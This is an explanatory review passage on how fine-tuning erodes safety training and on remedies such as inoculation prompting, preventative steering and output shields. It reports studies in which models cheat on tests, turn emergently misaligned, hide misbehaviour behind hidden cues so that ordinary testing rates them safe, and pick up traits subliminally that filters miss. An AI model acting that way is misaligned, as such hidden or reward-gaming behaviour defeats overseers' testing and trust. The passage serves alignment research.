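Developers often fine-tune a model after its safety training, training it further on examples of a particular task. Even fine-tuning on an ordinary task can undo some of the safety training. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a model fine-tuned on code gave unsafe answers to 80% of test queries and one fine-tuned on mathematics to 47%, against a safety threshold of 3%.

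A guard that only checks finished answers does not affect a model's further training. But developers can use a prompt or a steering vector during that training, or a filter to choose the training examples. Once they remove the prompt, vector or filter, the model may behave better or worse than one fine-tuned on the same task without it.

### How outside pressure changes what the weights learn

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on useful conversations in which 90% of the answers flatter the user. The developer wants the model to learn the subject matter but not the flattery. Let the model's chance of flattering be 1/(1 + e^(−(θ + s))), where θ represents the weights and s an outside influence. A positive s encourages flattery. θ starts at −3, so the model flatters 5% of the time without outside influence. Training changes θ until θ + s reaches 2.2, when the model flatters 90% of the time,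 matching the data. The developer then removes the influence, leaving only θ.

| Influence during training | s | θ after training | Flattery once the influence is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Discourages flattery | −3 | 5.2 | 99.4% |
| Encourages it a little | +3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Encourages it as much as the data | +5.2 | −3 | 5% |
| Encourages it more than the data | +7 | −4.8 | 0.8% |

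Training changes the weights to close the gap between the model's behaviour under the outside influence and the behaviour in the data. If a prompt keeps the model well behaved while the data contain bad behaviour, the weights must change enough to override the prompt, and the model behaves worse without it. If the data are flattering and the prompt already makes the model flatter, the weights change little. For example, when the next word in the data is flattering, a prompt that raises its probability from 5% to 90% cuts the size of the gradient on that word's logit from 0.95 to 0.1.

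This calculation assumes that training can't make the flattery depend on the influence, but it can when the influence is a prompt, because a prompt is part of the model's input. Suppose the same irrelevant sentence appears in every training example, and a second number φ is added to θ only when that sentence is present. If φ starts at 0, training raises θ and φ equally, so each provides half of the required rise of 5.2. The model then flatters 90% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, so testing it only without the sentence would underestimate what it had learned.

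### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In 2024, Kaifeng Lyu and others proposed Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, in which developers fine-tune a model without a safety prompt and add one at deployment. In the example above, this avoids training the weights to overcome the safety prompt, but the model still learns the bad behaviour in the data.

Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, is meant to prevent that. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it at deployment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits and used them on other topics. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model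 later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

The same team applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. A model trained to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice, for instance. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the unrelated misbehaviour, although the model still learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment in three smaller models from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and did better than placebo prompts.

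Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model only on programming answers that hard-coded the result of the one test shown in the question. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions without adopting the cheating. All four prompts worked better than Pure Tuning, Safe Testing.

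If inoculation works by reducing the pressure on the weights, prompts that bring out the trait more strongly before training should work better. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four of the five cases they checked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the Qwen model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards, so reduced pressure at the start can't be the whole explanation.

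Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt's meaning matters by changing what it meant to a model. After they taught the model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. They also taught the model that Alice writes in capitals, but "You are Alice" was a weaker inoculation against capitals.

In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a researcher on the Wichers project said that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen its tendency to cheat. This explanation corresponds to the last row of the table.

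Inoculation prompting is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" became much less effective when the researchers replaced "Behave" with "Respond". In two of six models, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Suppressing a trait doesn't necessarily teach the right alternative, either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, which is what a model should do instead of agreeing.

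### Misbehaviour that depends on context

An inoculated model might have learned less of the bad trait, or it might have learned to show the trait only when something like the training prompt is present. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for the second effect by replacing inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as a fact about Venus. Some of these also suppressed the trait, as the irrelevant sentence did in the flattery example. An inoculation prompt usually suppressed the trait less when the researchers rephrased it thousands of times, so that no fixed wording marked the training examples.

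This effect varied between experiments. In the experiment with insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and rephrasing the inoculation prompt removed its benefit. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more widely. Riché and Warncke used small models and one training run per condition, and they conclude only that the change of prompt sometimes explains part of inoculation's apparent benefit.

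In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) searched for the contexts in which misbehaviour returns. They compared answers to ordinary questions with answers to versions of the same questions that contained a cue from the training data. They tested three common remedies: inoculation, mixing bad examples with good ones, and training on good examples afterwards. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

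| Training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

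The remedies often helped even when a cue was present. After 10,000 harmless chats, the model misbehaved in only about one answer in 250 with the cue. But anyone who tested the four models with ordinary questions would have rated them all almost perfectly safe, and someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the right cue.

Inoculation could also make the misbehaviour stronger when its own prompt was present. Training on one dataset led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in a particular format. The researchers trained ten models on this dataset with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never called themselves Hitler without the prompt, but did so nearly every time when the researchers put it back. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the behaviour. Results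 varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left the models vulnerable only to prompts very similar to it.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed answers. The effect was smaller for GPT-4.1 when it had written those answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained it on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they later tested it with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if it had written them itself. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help in the same way.

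Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers. With the inoculation prompt present, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on answers with their reasoning, and 6.3% after training on the same answers without it. The reasoning may act as a longer inoculation prompt by explaining that the user wants a wrong answer.

Context also mattered in a much larger experiment at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. MacDiarmid and others trained models by reinforcement learning, and the models learned to cheat for reward and became misaligned as a result. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

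### Steering during training or afterwards

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers compute one by taking the model's average activations on answers that show the trait and subtracting its average activations on answers that don't. Subtracting the vector as the model runs reduces the trait. In preventative steering, developers instead add the vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards, so it has the same role as a positive s in the flattery example.

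In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two uses on a model that had to learn 1,000 facts about recent events. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent answers. They then set each method to the strength that brought this tendency back to its original level.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | General knowledge |
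|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% | Not affected by steering |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Vector added during training | 79% | Largely preserved |

For the model, stating a new fact is similar to inventing one, because its earlier training supported neither, so subtracting the vector after training may have suppressed both. Adding it during training let the model learn the facts without becoming much more likely to invent things. When Chen and Arditi added vectors while training on harmless data, sycophancy and invention fell from their usual low levels to about zero. We would expect this from the flattery example, because the weights have to compensate for a push that the data don't support.

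Preventative steering was less effective in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) than in Chen and Arditi's work. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or invented answers, which raised those traits to between 89% and 100% without steering. With steering at its strongest setting, the traits still reached between 28% and 95%. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

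The steering also had an unintended effect on how the models responded to harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering against invention reduced the success rate of attacks from 61% to 22%, while the rate of invention barely changed. Steering against sycophancy raised the attack success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%, but made the model slightly safer on another safety test. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be chance. Fine-tuning on invented answers had itself made the model much easier to attack, so steering against invention may mostly have prevented that damage rather than made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

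A vector or a set of extra weights may have an advantage over a prompt, because a user can't accidentally type something that resembles it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on network to produce the bad trait. They froze its weights and kept it attached while they trained a second add-on on the real task, then removed the first. Across three experiments, they found no new triggers for the bad behaviour with the basic version of this method, but many with inoculation prompting. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no more misbehaviour than in the original model, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

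A randomly initialised add-on of the same size had almost no effect, so the benefit did not come just from attaching something during training. But the basic version retained less of the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach, and versions that retained more left more triggers in place. The results across all nine experiments were too uncertain to show how much better the method is than prompting or steering.

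### What a data filter can miss

Developers can run an unsafe model behind a shield that filters its outputs, then train a new model on the outputs that pass. If the filter misses some bad outputs, the new model may learn to misbehave in the contexts they came from. In the training mixture with 20% insecure code, the harmless 80% made the model look safe but did not prevent it from learning from the insecure code.

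Training data can pass on a trait even when no example looks bad. In subliminal learning, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how the student later names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions. Human readers and language models acting as judges find little trace of the preference in the data, so a filter that checks each output has almost nothing to remove.

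In this example, the teacher's preference comes from a prompt, but training puts it in the student's weights. The flattery example shows why it matters when a prompt is present. A prompt that adds 5.2 makes the original model flatter 90% of the time. Training the model on those answers without the prompt raises θ until the model flatters that often by itself. If the prompt is also present during training, the model already matches the answers and θ doesn't change. This may be why inoculation left less of the behavior behind when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers.

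*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of transfer in models that process images, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Preferences for animals and faces passed to students through an unrelated task with pictures of numbers, and the effect grew as the students trained on more of the teacher's data. A preference for owls or certain faces is much simpler than a disposition to take dangerous actions, so these results don't show how readily such a disposition would pass through a safety filter. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompts can reduce subliminal transfer, but developers have to know which trait to ask for.

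### Training on guided answers

If training can move an unwanted influence into the weights, it can also move a useful one there. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) guides a model by comparing it with its version from before DPO. At each step, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, and picks the one whose probability rose by the largest factor during DPO.

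Suppose DPO changed the probabilities of three words from 50%, 10% and 0.1% to 40%, 30% and 3%, which are changes by factors of 0.8, 3 and 30. The method rules out the third word because 3% is less than a tenth of 40%, then picks the second because its factor is larger than the first's. Ordinary decoding that always takes the most likely word would pick the first, which DPO made less likely. The guided answers therefore exaggerate the changes DPO made. In one study, 40 human raters preferred them to ordinary answers from the same model in 58.7% of comparisons.

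Berdoz and colleagues then used the guided answers as training data. They began with a model trained on a tenth of a preference dataset. For each question in that tenth, they paired a guided answer, marked as better, with an ordinary answer from the model, marked as worse. They went back to the model from before direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it on these pairs, and used the result to generate better answers for another round. Without guidance, the final model scored nearly as well as one trained on the whole dataset.

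The final test used no guidance, so the training had improved the model's own disposition to give preferred answers. The scores came from a reward model that estimated which answers people would prefer, so they provide little evidence about rare harmful behaviour. The guidance depends on the difference that DPO made, and results were mixed for models trained with PPO. A model trained this way also learns any mistakes in the guidance, just as the robots learned to reproduce their filter's corrections.

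### From prompts to blocked actions

In the two-action example from reinforcement learning, the gradient was p(1 − p)(r_U − r_S), where p is the chance of the unsafe action U, and r_U and r_S are the rewards for U and for the safe action S. An inoculation prompt and a shield can both bring the gradient close to zero, but through different parts of the formula.

Suppose a flawed test gives a coding agent a reward of 1 for cheating and 0 for an honest attempt. If the agent cheats with probability p, the gradient towards cheating is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent cheats half the time, but only 0.0099 when a prompt asks it to cheat and it does so 99% of the time, so training then reinforces cheating very little. If a shield instead replaces each cheat with the honest attempt, and the algorithm credits the reward to the agent's original proposal, both proposals earn 0 and the gradient is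 0.

Under both inoculation and shielding, training changes the weights little, and the result depends on how the model behaved at the start and what training would otherwise have taught it. Inoculation keeps training from teaching bad behaviour to a model that mostly behaves well. The delivery drone's policy starts by choosing at random, and the shield removes the training signal that would have made it safer, so the policy stays dangerous. A shield around a language agent could stop a flawed reward from teaching a well-behaved agent to cheat, or stop a badly behaved one from learning that its actions cause harm.

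An agent trained with an inoculation prompt does cheat during training, whereas a shield prevents the cheating from taking effect. Riché and colleagues note that the prompt can also lead the agent to explore more unwanted strategies. Nevertheless, MacDiarmid and others reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, points out that general prompts worked well in that setting, while supervised fine-tuning seemed to need prompts that described the exact misbehaviour.

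A blocked tool call rarely earns the same reward as a permitted one. If the block wastes a step, the agent has an incentive to stop proposing the call. If the refusal contains advice that helps the agent finish its task, training could reinforce the forbidden proposal, as it did when the backup controller outperformed the policy. Developers who penalise the misbehaviour they detect also risk teaching the model to conceal it.

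The studies by Tan, Wichers, Dubiński and their colleagues all leave reinforcement learning to future work, and the Anthropic experiment used prompts rather than blocking actions. These results suggest what to look for in a shielded language agent but don't establish how it would behave. A direct test would train two groups of agents from the same model with the same tasks and rewards, one with a permission check that blocks forbidden calls and one without it. Researchers would then run both groups in a sandbox with the check off.

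They would also need to vary the agents' input, because an agent could learn to avoid forbidden calls only when that input includes refusal messages or a description of the permission system. They could test for this by running the agents with the check off, first with its description still in the prompt and then without it.
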